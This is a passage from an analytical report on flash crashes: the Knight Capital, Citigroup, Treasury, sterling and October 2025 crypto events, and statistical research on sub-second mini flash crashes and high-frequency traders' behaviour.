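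The new code reused an on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer stop by itself. In late July 2012 a technician copied the new code to the router's eight servers but missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

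When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the setting started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight bought $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

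Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before trading began, Knight's system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC considered them a chance to fix the fault before the market opened. The emails contained the essential clue, but a reader would have needed to recognize Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

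At the opening, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account that held trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from because the account collected them from several sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight took on an average of about $2.5 million of unwanted positions a second, so at an even pace it would have passed the limit within the first second. The main monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

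Knight's technology staff searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too, and the router sent even more orders. The SEC reports how long the episode lasted but not what ended it. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders without anyone identifying Power Peg as the cause. Knight's staff had no guidance on when to disconnect it, so they tried to diagnose the problem first.

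### Citigroup's basket order, 2 May 2022

On a British bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London trading subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge, but typed 58 million into the field for share-index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a $444 billion basket of sell orders in 349 stocks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), which announced a fine of £27.8 million, describes what happened to the order almost minute by minute.

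Two technical failures helped hide the mistake. A tool the trader could have used to build the basket was unavailable, and so was a data feed that supplied the index price. Without the feed, the order system used a default price of −1 and displayed the basket's value as −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and took the figure as confirmation, although other fields on the screen showed the true total.

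At 8:56 a.m. a box appeared with 711 warnings, only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Most were "soft" warnings, and the trader overrode all of these at once without reading the whole list. The warning meant to catch an oversized basket could not show the total because of the missing market data. "Hard" limits, which a trader cannot override, cancelled 58 of the orders, worth $248 billion. A final box displayed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

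| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as typed | 349 | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard limits | 291 | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Left after further automatic suspensions | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before cancellation | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The trader had chosen a VWAP algorithm, which was set to spread the sales over the rest of the day. This choice probably limited the damage more than any human supervisor did, since the algorithm had sold less than 1% of what it accepted when the trader cancelled the order. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain dropped to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

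Two teams were supposed to notice such errors. The first, which normally watched orders from the bank's own traders, had handed over its duties eight minutes earlier because of planned leave. The desk that took over mainly served outside clients. It received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none of them. As the market fell, its staff answered clients' questions about the drop, called other trading desks and searched newswires for an explanation. The second team's software had filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and the team sent its first email about the problem 20 minutes after the order was cancelled.

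The trader found the error at 9:07 while looking at a different system, which measured the trading book's overall exposure. The trader expected it to show a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. It instead showed an $800 million position that would gain if they fell, and the figure was increasing rapidly. This discrepancy alerted the trader to the error, which 711 warnings had not done. Cancelling the order took several attempts and succeeded at 9:10:30. Noticing the error had taken about 11 minutes, and stopping the order took another three and a half.

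It is hard to tell a fault at one firm from a market-wide collapse while prices are falling. Citigroup's monitoring staff had alerts about the order in their own system and still searched the newswires for a cause outside the bank. Traders at other firms saw only the falling prices and had even less reason to suspect a typing error.

### US Treasuries, 15 October 2014

US government bonds, or Treasuries, trade in the world's deepest market for government debt. A bond's yield, the return to someone who buys at the current price, falls when its price rises. Starting at 9:33 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year Treasury fell from 2.02% to 1.86% in six minutes. By 9:45 it was back at 1.99%. As in a flash crash, the price moved suddenly and quickly reversed, but the initial move was upward.

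Staff of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed, the SEC and the CFTC investigated the day's swing in Treasury yields in *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015). Weak retail sales figures had come out at 8:30. In the past, a surprise of that size would have lowered the yield by about 0.02 percentage points. It initially fell much further, partly because investors who had bet on rising interest rates were closing their positions. Neither the figures nor those bets explain the fall and rebound that began an hour later, for which the staff found no single cause.

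They did find that the market had become thin. The volume of waiting orders shrank for an hour beforehand, and between 9:30 and 9:45 it was about a fifth of its usual level in the ten-year bond. The two main groups of liquidity providers protected themselves in different ways. Bank dealers quoted much wider spreads and at times offered almost no bonds for sale. Principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and often at high speed, kept their spreads narrow but offered smaller amounts. In the futures market the spread averaged 1.2 price steps that day, compared with 1.05 on calm days, so anyone who judged liquidity by the spread would have missed most of the deterioration, as in 2010.

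Trading volume was six to ten times its normal level during the 12 minutes, and the fast firms' share of it rose to about 70% as prices climbed. Some of their algorithms sold to eager buyers, as market makers do. Others bought aggressively while already holding bonds or futures, which increased their bets rather than hedging them. The fast firms' combined position barely changed because the two groups of algorithms nearly offset each other. Data on whole firms or the whole sector would therefore not have shown the behaviour that pushed the price.

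The staff also found two oddities they could not connect to the price movement. At about 9:34 a few firms cancelled huge numbers of orders far from the current price, which briefly slowed the futures exchange's computers. Trades in which the same firm was both buyer and seller reached 14.9% of volume in the ten-year bond as prices rose, against 5.6% on the staff's comparison days. Such trades can occur by accident when a firm runs several algorithms at once.

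No circuit breaker ended the rise. The platforms for trading the bonds themselves had none, and the futures exchange did not halt trading. The best clue to why the rise ended is in the order book for 30-year bond futures, where traders could see only the ten nearest price levels on each side. At about 9:39 the rising price brought several large sell orders into this visible range, and the price turned at almost the same moment. Most of those orders never traded. If they did cause the reversal, it was enough for traders to see them, but the only evidence that they caused it is the timing.

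Some participants had switched off their automatic quotes and gone back to trading manually or by telephone. This reduced their own risk, and they could do it without understanding what was happening. Nobody appears to have understood the event as it happened, and the official explanation nine months later still only listed contributing conditions.

### Sterling, 7 October 2016

Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by almost 9% against the dollar in 38 seconds. *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, compares the spot and futures markets second by second. In the spot market, currencies trade directly between institutions and on dozens of electronic platforms, while currency futures trade on exchanges such as CME.

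| London time | Sterling futures on CME | Spot price on Reuters, a major platform |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 to 00:07:11 | Open | Falls from $1.2600 to $1.2494, with near-normal spreads |
| 00:07:15 | A ten-second pause begins | Reaches $1.24; spreads widen sharply |
| 00:07:29 | Price hits its lower limit; no trades below it for two minutes | Still falling |
| 00:07:34 | At the limit | Reaches $1.20; bids run out on several platforms |
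| 00:07:41 | At the limit | Reaches its low of $1.1491 |
| 00:08 to 00:09 | At the limit | Trades between $1.20 and $1.22 |
| 00:09:29 | A two-minute halt begins | Low volumes and a wide range of prices |
| 00:11:57 | A second ten-second pause begins | Still volatile; settles by about 00:20 |

The original trigger of the sterling flash crash remains unknown. Early commentators blamed a *Financial Times* article about tough Brexit negotiations, but it appeared at 00:07:13, ten seconds after the fall began, and repeated remarks that other news sites had already carried. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, published more than a year after the crash, did not identify a precise trigger, but its data confirmed that investment banks and other dealers had made the fall worse by leaving the market.

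The factors that amplified the fall are clearer. Dealers who have sold currency options often need to sell more sterling as it falls, to keep their overall exposure steady. Many clients had also left stop-loss orders. Data from 12 large banks suggest that hedging and stop-loss orders together could have required up to £3.5 billion of sales as sterling fell to its low. Only a little over £2 billion changed hands on CME and Reuters in the ten minutes around the event. The estimate is an upper bound, because dealers could delay some of their hedging. But the potential sales levelled off at about the price where sterling stopped falling, which suggests that the fall may have ended when this mechanical selling ran out.

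The BIS concluded that the halts in futures trading may have made matters worse in the spot market. Some automated market makers use CME prices to guide their own quotes and hedge their positions there, and they can do neither during a halt. Spot spreads widened in the same second as the first pause, but the price fall that triggered it could have widened them on its own, and the BIS could not separate the two effects. Spot prices also recovered from their low while futures were still stuck at their limit, which weakens the case against the halts. CME's five-second pause in 2010 covered the market where the fall began, whereas most sterling trading in 2016 took place on platforms without circuit breakers.

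The people on duty were poorly placed to help. It was early morning in Asia, and some institutions' staff there had less experience of sterling and were allowed to take only small risks. Some were also wary of breaking conduct rules by trading at such unusual prices. Firms that withdrew stayed out for two to 30 minutes, and many needed a manager's approval to restart their systems. Human judgement therefore affected the recovery more than the fall, which ended before anyone could have consulted a manager. Many firms told the investigators that they were content to have stayed out, even though buying at the low would have been very profitable.

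### The crypto cascade, 10 October 2025

Much cryptocurrency trading takes place in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a currency such as Bitcoin and never expire. Traders deposit only a fraction of a contract's value, so someone who deposits $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position loses the entire deposit if the price falls by 10%. Exchanges therefore close positions automatically when the deposit runs low, as *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes. This forced liquidation protects the exchange but adds sales to a falling market.

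On 10 October 2025, US President Donald Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell by more than 14% from its high that day, and a smaller token, ATOM, briefly dropped from $4 to $0.001 on the exchange Binance, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. The tariff was real news, so only the most extreme and short-lived prices fit the definition of a flash crash. Lawyers at Seward & Kissel wrote in *Gone in 60 seconds* that the main cause was still in dispute, and that suspected causes ranged from excessive borrowing to a deliberate attack.

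The steep phase started at 20:50 UTC. Exchanges liquidated $6.93 billion of positions in the next 40 minutes, including about $3.2 billion in the minute from 21:15, according to Amberdata's *How 3.21b vanished in 60 seconds*. Amberdata counted a total of $9.89 billion over 14 hours, while most accounts give about $19 billion. CryptoSlate's *Weekend ‘Crypto Black Friday’ liquidation cascade* puts the figure for one exchange, Hyperliquid, above $10 billion, so these counts cannot cover the same trades. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the discrepancy because Binance no longer publishes detailed records of its liquidations, according to *Where does the criticality live?* (2026).

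Hyperliquid's records are public and identify every forced trade. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used them to test the popular idea of a chain reaction, in which each liquidation pushes the price down and triggers the next. The strength of such a reaction depends on a branching ratio:

λ = k × ρ

Here k is the proportional price fall that one dollar of forced selling causes, and ρ is the further forced selling, in dollars, per unit of proportional price fall. If λ is 0.5, each dollar of forced selling leads to another 50 cents, then 25 cents, and so on. The total is the initial amount divided by 1 − λ, which in this case is double the initial amount. As λ approaches 1, the total grows without limit.

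Garcia Seuma estimated λ for Hyperliquid at 0.1 to 0.2, so the chain reaction enlarged the initial selling by 11% to 25%. On this evidence, the crash was severe because the first shock was large, many indebted positions were exposed to it and buyers withdrew. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* instead describes a "margin-driven liquidation spiral", but the two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The estimate covers one exchange, so a price fall on Hyperliquid that began with liquidations on Binance would count as an outside shock. Hyperliquid's emergency mechanism also took over 63% of the forced sales without sending them to the order book, which lowered λ when the selling was heaviest.

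As a further last resort, exchanges used auto-deleveraging, which closes winning traders' positions to cover losses that losing traders can no longer pay. Hyperliquid closed about $2 billion of positions this way, concentrated in the five minutes after 21:16, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) reports that Binance and other large venues used it too. The procedure kept exchanges solvent, but it could also close one side of a careful trader's hedge without warning.

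Traders could see prices falling, and on Hyperliquid they could even see other people's positions, but many could do little in response. According to FTI Consulting, exchanges could liquidate positions before their owners could react, and frozen screens prevented some traders from reducing their risk or moving money between exchanges. No common circuit breaker could stop trading everywhere at once. The cascade most likely ended because few vulnerable positions remained. On Hyperliquid, 88% of the forced selling took place within 30 minutes, and the value of open contracts fell by 45% to 70%.

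A simulation suggests why buyers withdrew. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk, 2026) tested two trading programs on Binance's records of the crash. A simple market maker that kept its spread constant bought all the way down and lost heavily. A program that followed the imbalance between buy and sell orders sold early and made a large profit. That profit is probably exaggerated, because neither program traded in the real market and the test ignored delays. The market maker's losses are more instructive, because they show what a firm could expect if it kept quoting as usual.

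### Who could have stopped each event

| Event | What started it | How fast it grew | What people could see | When they understood it | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | Old code on one of eight servers | 4 million trades in 45 minutes | Large positions of unclear origin | After at least one failed fix | Knight stopped the orders; exact step unclear |
| Treasuries, 2014 | Unknown | Yield down 0.16 points in 6 minutes | Narrow spreads and few waiting orders | No full explanation after nine months | Unknown; large sell orders came into view |
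| Sterling, 2016 | Unknown | Almost 9% in 38 seconds | Gaps in prices and halted futures | Trigger unknown a year later | Probably the end of mechanical selling |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Dollar amount typed as index units | Index down 4% within 5 minutes | 711 warnings, then a falling market | After 11 minutes | The trader cancelled the order |
| Crypto, 2025 | Tariff news; other causes in dispute | $6.9 billion liquidated in 40 minutes | Falling prices and some frozen screens | Main cause still in dispute | Probably a lack of positions left to liquidate |

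Knight and Citigroup could each have stopped their own orders at any moment, but did not know that they should. In the other three events, more knowledge would have helped less, because no participant controlled the missing orders. A dealer who had diagnosed the sterling crash at 00:07:20 could have bought some pounds, at considerable risk, but could not have made other dealers return to the market.

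Exchanges can pause their own markets, and a central bank can sometimes steady a market by trading in it. In January 2015 the Swiss National Bank stopped holding down the franc's value against the euro, and the franc rose by about 41% in 20 minutes. According to the BIS, the bank then calmed the market by trading within a range of prices, which gave others the confidence to return. However, the bank had caused the shock itself, so it didn't need time to work out what had happened.

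One event can also be both a firm's fault and a market-wide collapse. Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion of shares, yet prices fell across Europe, probably because there were few buyers on a holiday and some of them withdrew. If the trader had noticed the error later, cancelling the order might not have brought those buyers back immediately.

### What investigated cases leave out

Investigators choose events that caused large losses or frightened the public. Errors that a control catches in the first second rarely lead to a published report. The Knight and Citigroup cases therefore show how controls fail but not how often, and a reader who knows only these cases will probably underestimate how well the controls work.

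Smaller errors usually become public only after a disaster. In October 2011 Knight accidentally used test data to produce live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without considering whether others could also send mistaken orders. In May 2018 a Citigroup desk lost $2.7 million after its staff overlooked half of a paired order, partly because their monitoring system did not rank alerts by size. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority describes this incident and the supervisors' repeated complaints about the bank's trading controls. The incident might never have become public without the bank's much larger error in 2022. Other firms have presumably made similar errors without a later disaster, so small incidents may predict large ones less well than these two cases suggest.

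Regulators also write enforcement documents to establish that a firm broke the rules, which encourages them to list every missing safeguard. Both firms settled, Knight without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the regulators' reasoning. Their claim that a hard limit on the total value of a basket would have blocked Citigroup's order is certainly right, and the bank's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013. The claim that Knight could have prevented its losses by monitoring the 97 emails is weaker, since it depends on how many similar messages staff received on ordinary days.

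Investigators who examine a market-wide collapse closely will find several unusual things about that day, some of which had no effect. The best protection against mistaking these for causes is to compare the day with days without a collapse. The US Treasury and other agencies did this and found that trades as large as those on 15 October occurred regularly without moving prices much. The investigators of the sterling crash compared that night's trading conditions with only the four preceding days.

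Evidence is also better where records are available. CME and Reuters each handled perhaps 5–10% of sterling trading in normal times, and Hyperliquid dominates research on the crypto crash partly because its data are open. Finally, all five events lasted minutes and were impossible to overlook. A price that collapses and recovers within a second may cost a few investors money without anyone opening an inquiry.

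## Statistical studies of very short crashes

Researchers have to search trading records to find crashes that last about a second or less. On 7 October 2008, for example, shares in the bank Goldman Sachs lost $1.89, or 1.6%, in less than 400 milliseconds and then returned at once to their earlier level. The fall consisted of 58 trades totalling 86,000 shares. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) uses this fall as an example of a mini flash crash, which other researchers call an ultrafast extreme event. There are thousands of these events, so researchers can compare them with one another, which they cannot do with a single crash like that of 2010. Much of the disagreement about these events arises because public price records do not identify the traders.

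### What counts as a very short crash

Most studies use a definition from Nanex, the data company that disputed the official account of the 2010 crash. A fall in a share's price qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The price ticks down at least ten times before it ticks up.
- The total change exceeds 0.8%.
- The whole fall takes less than 1.5 seconds.

A spike is a rise that meets the same conditions in reverse. The definition does not require the price to recover, so it includes some events that are not flash crashes in the usual sense.

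The time limit makes little difference to the count. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* applied the definition to 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two years, then repeated the search with a limit of two seconds.

| Year | Events within 1.5 seconds | Events within 2 seconds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 526 | 585 | 11% |
| 2021 | 1,461 | 1,564 | 7% |

The size threshold probably matters more, because it is the same for every share and every period. If a share costs less than $12.50, ten one-cent steps add up to more than 0.8%, so the threshold excludes nothing. A move of 0.8% is also less unusual in a turbulent month than in a calm one, so the count can rise with general volatility even if fast trading has not changed.

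An influential 2018 study by Brogaard and colleagues divided the trading day into ten-second intervals. Instead of using a fixed threshold, its main method selected the 0.1% of intervals with the largest price changes. A US trading day has 2,340 such intervals, so this rule selects two or three per share per day on average, even in calm periods. The rule is reasonable for collecting events to study traders' behaviour, but it cannot show how often crashes happen, because it selects the same proportion of intervals however large the price changes are.

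### The claimed change below one second

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues made the best-known claim about these events in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012). They found 18,520 crashes and spikes in Nanex's millisecond price records for 2006 to 2011, more than ten per trading day across the market. Shorter events were much more common, with about ten times as many lasting 100–200 milliseconds as 900–1,000.

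Johnson and colleagues argued that market behaviour changes at about the timescale of human reactions. To test this, they checked whether the sizes of all events lasting at least a given time followed a power law, in which the number of events falls by a constant factor each time the size doubles. Price changes over longer periods roughly follow such a law. Events of more than a second fitted it well, but the fit broke down as they added shorter ones. They placed the change at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in checkmate, and in many activities a person needs about a second to notice a signal and act on it. They concluded that people and machines set prices together in events longer than this, but that in shorter ones only machines trade, and many of them use similar strategies.

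In *Brave new world*, a review for the British government, Johnson and Zhao pointed out that a person with the power to halt enough trading could in principle have interrupted the 2010 crash, but that nobody could interrupt a crash that is over in half a second. This is true whether or not the market behaves differently at that speed.

The evidence for the change is indirect, because Johnson and colleagues observed the sizes of price moves and inferred who was trading. Far fewer events lasted longer than one second than lasted less, and a statistical test is less likely to reject a power law in a small sample, so part of the apparent change could be an effect of sample size. The match with human reaction times is also less exact than it appears. A trader who recognises danger after 650 milliseconds has not yet sent an order, so human trades cannot explain why a crash of 700 milliseconds would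 differ from one of 600. Johnson and colleagues wrote that other explanations might fit, and that choosing between them might require data on who made each trade.

They also reported that the ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions, and that events became more frequent around the 2008 banking crisis. They compared the events to the tiny cracks that appear in an aircraft's fuselage before it breaks. A simpler explanation is that bank shares were extremely volatile in 2008, so more of their ordinary movements would have crossed a fixed 0.8% threshold. The peer-reviewed version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), suggested "a degree of causality" between the short events and later instability, but the timing alone cannot establish that.

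### People and robots in one market

In a laboratory, researchers can control how fast the machines trade. For *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets*, Cartlidge and Cliff ran experiments in March 2012 in which six students and six robots traded in a small electronic market for ten minutes at a time. Half of each group bought and half sold. Each participant received a stream of client orders with price limits, and whenever a student received an order, a robot in the same role received an identical one. If buyers and sellers were paired at random, about half of all trades would be between two students or two robots. A higher share would mean that students and robots tended to trade within their own group.

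The researchers ran the market 24 times, discarding one run because of a technical failure, and varied how long the robots paused between actions.

| Robots' pause | Trades between two people or two robots |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 58.5% |
| 1 second | 54.2% |
| 5 seconds | 53.5% |
| 10 seconds | 47.5% |

Only the result for the fastest robots differed reliably from 50%. Cartlidge and Cliff called this tentative support for Johnson's claim, but noted that the share rose gradually as the robots got faster, whereas Johnson and colleagues had described an abrupt change. Even with the fastest robots, more than 40% of trades still paired a person with a machine. The result could arise because robots and people received new orders at the same moment, which let quick robots trade with one another before the students had entered a price. The robots also woke whenever a new order or trade arrived,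 so the pause is an imperfect measure of their speed.

These markets could not produce a crash, because each trader could only buy or only sell, and every order had a price limit. The experiment therefore tested whether fast machines trade more with each other, but not whether this makes prices unstable.

An earlier set of seven usable runs, from 2011, seemed to show direct harm. Students captured 96% of the profit theoretically available to them when the robots were slow, but 91% when they were fast. The team later found a programming error that made the robots accept prices as much as 15% away from their own side's best quote. In the 2012 runs, with that limit cut to 1%, the robots' speed had no clear effect on the market's efficiency. *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments* (Cartlidge and Cliff, 2018) reports that the 2013 paper by Johnson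 and colleagues cites as support a contrast between an efficient slow market and an inefficient fast one, but the corrected experiments do not show that contrast. The faulty runs may still be informative. The slow robots had the same error and the students did well against them, so speed seems to have made the faulty program more costly for the people trading with it.

A later experiment did produce crashes. Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024), in *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots*, let participants choose robots and start, stop or replace them at will while also trading by hand. The University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets* reports flash crashes and price surges early in these sessions, but none in comparison sessions with only manual trading. Spreads were also wider in the early periods. This is better causal evidence than any price record, because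 the researchers decided which groups had robots. However, the participants were new to their robots, and the early timing of the crashes suggests that inexperience played a part.

### Orders that sweep through one exchange

Golub and colleagues offered a more mundane explanation for the events in real markets. The US order protection rule generally bars an exchange from executing a trade while another exchange displays a better price, but it covers only the best bid and best offer on each exchange, not the orders waiting behind them.

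A trader in a hurry can use an intermarket sweep order. The trader sends enough orders to other exchanges to match their best quotes, and marks the main order to show that this has been done. The receiving exchange can then execute the main order straight through its own book without checking prices elsewhere. Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares and two exchanges have these bids:

| Exchange | Best bid | Next bids |
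|---|---|---|
| A | 100 shares at $50.00 | 100 at $49.90, then 800 at $49.50 |
| B | 100 shares at $50.00 | 900 at $49.99 |

The trader sends 100 shares to B, which satisfies the rule, and 900 to A. The price on A drops 1%, to $49.50, while buyers on B are still offering $49.99 for 900 shares. If the price had fallen in at least ten steps instead of two, this would count as a mini flash crash.

Golub and colleagues examined all 5,140 crashes and spikes that Nanex had identified in September to November 2008 and May 2010. Each took place on a single exchange. The average event lasted 413 milliseconds, moved the price by 2.45% and involved 19 trades. They attributed an event to a sweep if all its trades carried the sweep mark, apart from any initial trades at the best available prices. Sweeps accounted for 68% of events. In another 5%, an exchange itself forwarded part of an ordinary order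 to rivals with better prices, then filled the rest from its own book. The remaining 28% fitted neither description.

This explanation is consistent with crashes and spikes being about equally common, because a sweep can go through either the buy side or the sell side of the book. Johnson and colleagues took the similar frequencies as evidence against a faulty regulation as the cause, but this evidence only rules out regulations that treat falls and rises differently, such as restrictions on short selling.

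A single large order can generate dozens of trades, so many of these crashes do not require a chain reaction between algorithms. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) tested how often single orders trigger such events. According to *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, the 2017 paper found that 60% of the events in 2007 and 2008 were each triggered by a single large market order. That is close to the share Golub and colleagues attributed to sweeps, though the two methods may not have identified the same events.

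The sweep mark shows what type of order hit the book, but not who sent it or why. Ordinary investors cannot send sweeps directly, and Golub and colleagues speculated from the speed and size of the moves that HFT firms were responsible. But brokers can also send sweeps, including on behalf of slow clients. Sweeps may also be partly a symptom of falling liquidity. Golub and colleagues cite research on the 2010 crash which found that traders use more sweeps as liquidity falls. They also found that displayed liquidity was often unreliable. In 38% of events, the best quote on the public feed vanished without anyone trading against it.

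US routing rules cannot fully explain very short crashes, because such crashes also occur in Europe, where these rules do not apply.

### What fast traders do during extreme moves

To find out who trades during these events, researchers need records that identify the firms, like those Kirilenko and colleagues used for the 2010 crash. Brogaard and colleagues had such data for their ten-second intervals and found that HFT firms on average supplied liquidity during extreme moves, but demanded it when several shares moved sharply at once.

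Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*, found the same split among firms with a contract to make markets. They studied 2013 trading in 37 large French shares, using a test for sustained price drift and order records in which the exchange and the French regulator had labelled each type of trader. The designated market makers, most of them HFT firms or banks with HFT operations, bought when a single share fell but sold when several fell together. In those wider falls, slower traders bought the shares at a discount.

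A likely reason is that a market maker can spread the risk of one falling share across many others, but not when they all fall. A general fall also suggests that the sellers know something the market maker doesn't. The contracts gave firms little reason to accept this risk, because they offered no reward for staying in a falling market. Firms had to quote both buying and selling prices 95% of the time, so they could be absent for about 25 minutes of an eight-and-a-half-hour session. They had to be at the best price in each share only 10% of the time.

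In Britain, the FCA examined shares in the FTSE 350 index from January 2014 to June 2015 and found that a different group, "hybrid" firms, appeared to drive the extreme moves by trading aggressively in the direction of the price. These firms trade mainly for clients but may use technology similar to that of HFT firms. Barnes reports in *FCA says HFT firms exacerbate and profit from flash crashes* that both HFT firms and agency traders made the events worse, and that the HFT firms profited from them. These findings are consistent with the possibility that many sweeps start with a client's order. They also suggest that a very fast order does not necessarily come from an HFT firm.

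The fastest crashes are the hardest to interpret because small changes in method can reverse a study's findings. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, identified crashes from the sequence of price ticks, without assuming a fixed duration, so they could time the start and end of each one exactly. They found no evidence that high-frequency trading (HFT) firms trigger the crashes, but the firms did trade in the direction of the price move during them and made it worse.

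The exact timing of a crash matters because a firm's behaviour can change within a second. Suppose a firm sells 500 shares during a half-second crash and buys 800 in the nine seconds afterwards. Researchers who study the ten-second interval as a whole will see a net purchase of 300 shares and may conclude that the firm steadied the market, even though its sales deepened the fall before its purchases helped the recovery.

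Earlier versions of this research reached different conclusions. In July 2019, *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events* (Desagre, Laly and colleagues, 2019) described HFT firms' behaviour during Nasdaq crashes as "virtuous". By December, Desagre and colleagues were calling it "ambiguous". A 2020 version of the French study, *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, concluded that HFT firms consume liquidity when the market most needs it and worsen price falls unrelated to fundamental value. The 2025 version found that market makers' behaviour depends on how many shares are falling, and that the initial selling is on average well informed, because part of the price change is permanent. Revisions this large show how sensitive the results are to the choice of events. The difference between one falling share and several deserves the most confidence, since it appears in two studies with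 different markets and methods.

### Mechanism and recovery from 2007 to 2021

*Ultrafast Extreme Events* compared its results for 2014 and 2021 with findings for 2007 and 2008. In all these years, a single jump in the best bid or offer often made up much of the price move. Between 40% and 62% of events included a jump of more than 0.5%. The largest jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading, as one would expect if the order book had gaps. Spreads began to widen before the event started. Many events occurred just after the main session opened at 9:30 a.m. or closed at 4 p.m., when traders are building up or withdrawing their orders.

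The paper proposes that cancellations leave gaps in the book, and that a market order then moves the price across them. Because any trader could cancel the orders or send the market order, it concludes that the mix of people and machines does not matter. Its data cannot establish this, because they cover trades and best quotes but not the deeper book or traders' identities, and so do not show the cancellations on which the explanation depends. The years studied also do not allow a comparison with a market before HFT, since HFT's share of US trading peaked around 2008 and 2009. The comparison does show that the pattern persisted through 14 years of changes in technology and regulation.

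To measure recovery, the paper uses a ratio:

ηₙ = (S_end − Sₙ) / (S_end − S_start)

S_start and S_end are the prices at the beginning and end of the event, and Sₙ is the price n trades later. If a share falls from $100 to $99 and then trades at $99.80, the ratio is 0.8. A value of 1 means full recovery, 0 means none, and a negative value means the price has kept moving in the same direction.

Some prices recovered after a single trade, but most stayed close to their extreme at first. Within 50 to 100 trades it was usually clear whether a share would recover almost completely or only in part. Very few kept falling or rising. In 2007 and 2008, near-complete recoveries came faster in the first few trades, and prices were more likely to show almost no recovery after crashes than after spikes. In 2021 prices recovered less well after spikes than after crashes, perhaps because traders in a rising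 market were content with higher prices.

These results weaken a common argument that news did not cause the events. Johnson and colleagues illustrated theirs with a crash and a spike that reversed almost immediately, and the 2013 paper treats rapid recovery as a sign that news was not the cause. That inference fails where the price stays down. The ratio is limited, though, because it counts trades instead of seconds. In a busy share, 100 trades may take only moments, so the ratio would not show a recovery five minutes later.

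### Frequency, harm and cause

In all the studies, very short crashes are frequent across the market but rare in any one large share. The 2014 count averages about five events per share for the whole year, and the 2021 count nearly 15. Much of the increase came from one day, 28 January 2021, when a wave of buying forced traders who had bet against certain shares to buy them back. The search found 492 events that day, 444 of them in American Airlines. Without those 444, the 2021 total would still be almost double that of 2014. But two years are too few to establish a trend, and the samples differ too much from Johnson's to extend the comparison back to 2006.

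The direct cost of a typical event is modest. Golub and colleagues' average event involved about 14,000 shares. If the shares cost $50 and the price fell evenly by 2.45%, the sellers would receive about $9,000 less than at the starting price. The effect on other traders lasts longer than the crash. The spread across all exchanges averaged 0.24% of the price in the minute before an event and 0.58% in the minute after, and the number of shares buyers wanted at the best bid fell by 19%. Because spreads had been stable beforehand, the event or its immediate cause probably widened them. The average effect may be smaller in calmer times, because the researchers chose the four months with the most crashes, which were among the most turbulent of the period.

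An average over thousands of events would not reveal the occasional crash that does much more damage. On 23 March 2012, for example, the exchange operator BATS listed its own shares at $15.25. A series of sweep orders on Nasdaq drove the price to a fraction of a cent within 1.5 seconds, and BATS withdrew the shares from trading that day.

The cause of these crashes is the hardest thing to establish, because each type of data leaves out something different. Public records show the order type but not the sender. The French and Nasdaq records identify groups of traders, but they don't show whether a group that sold during a crash caused the fall or responded to it. Laboratory experiments solve that problem because researchers assign the robots, but the experiments involve only a few students in a simple market. The best-supported conclusion is that a large order meeting a thin order book is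 enough to produce many of these events, without a chain reaction between machines. The evidence does not rule out chain reactions in the 28% of events that Golub and colleagues could not classify, or in the wider falls during which fast firms switch from buying to selling.

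## Models of how fast traders destabilise one another

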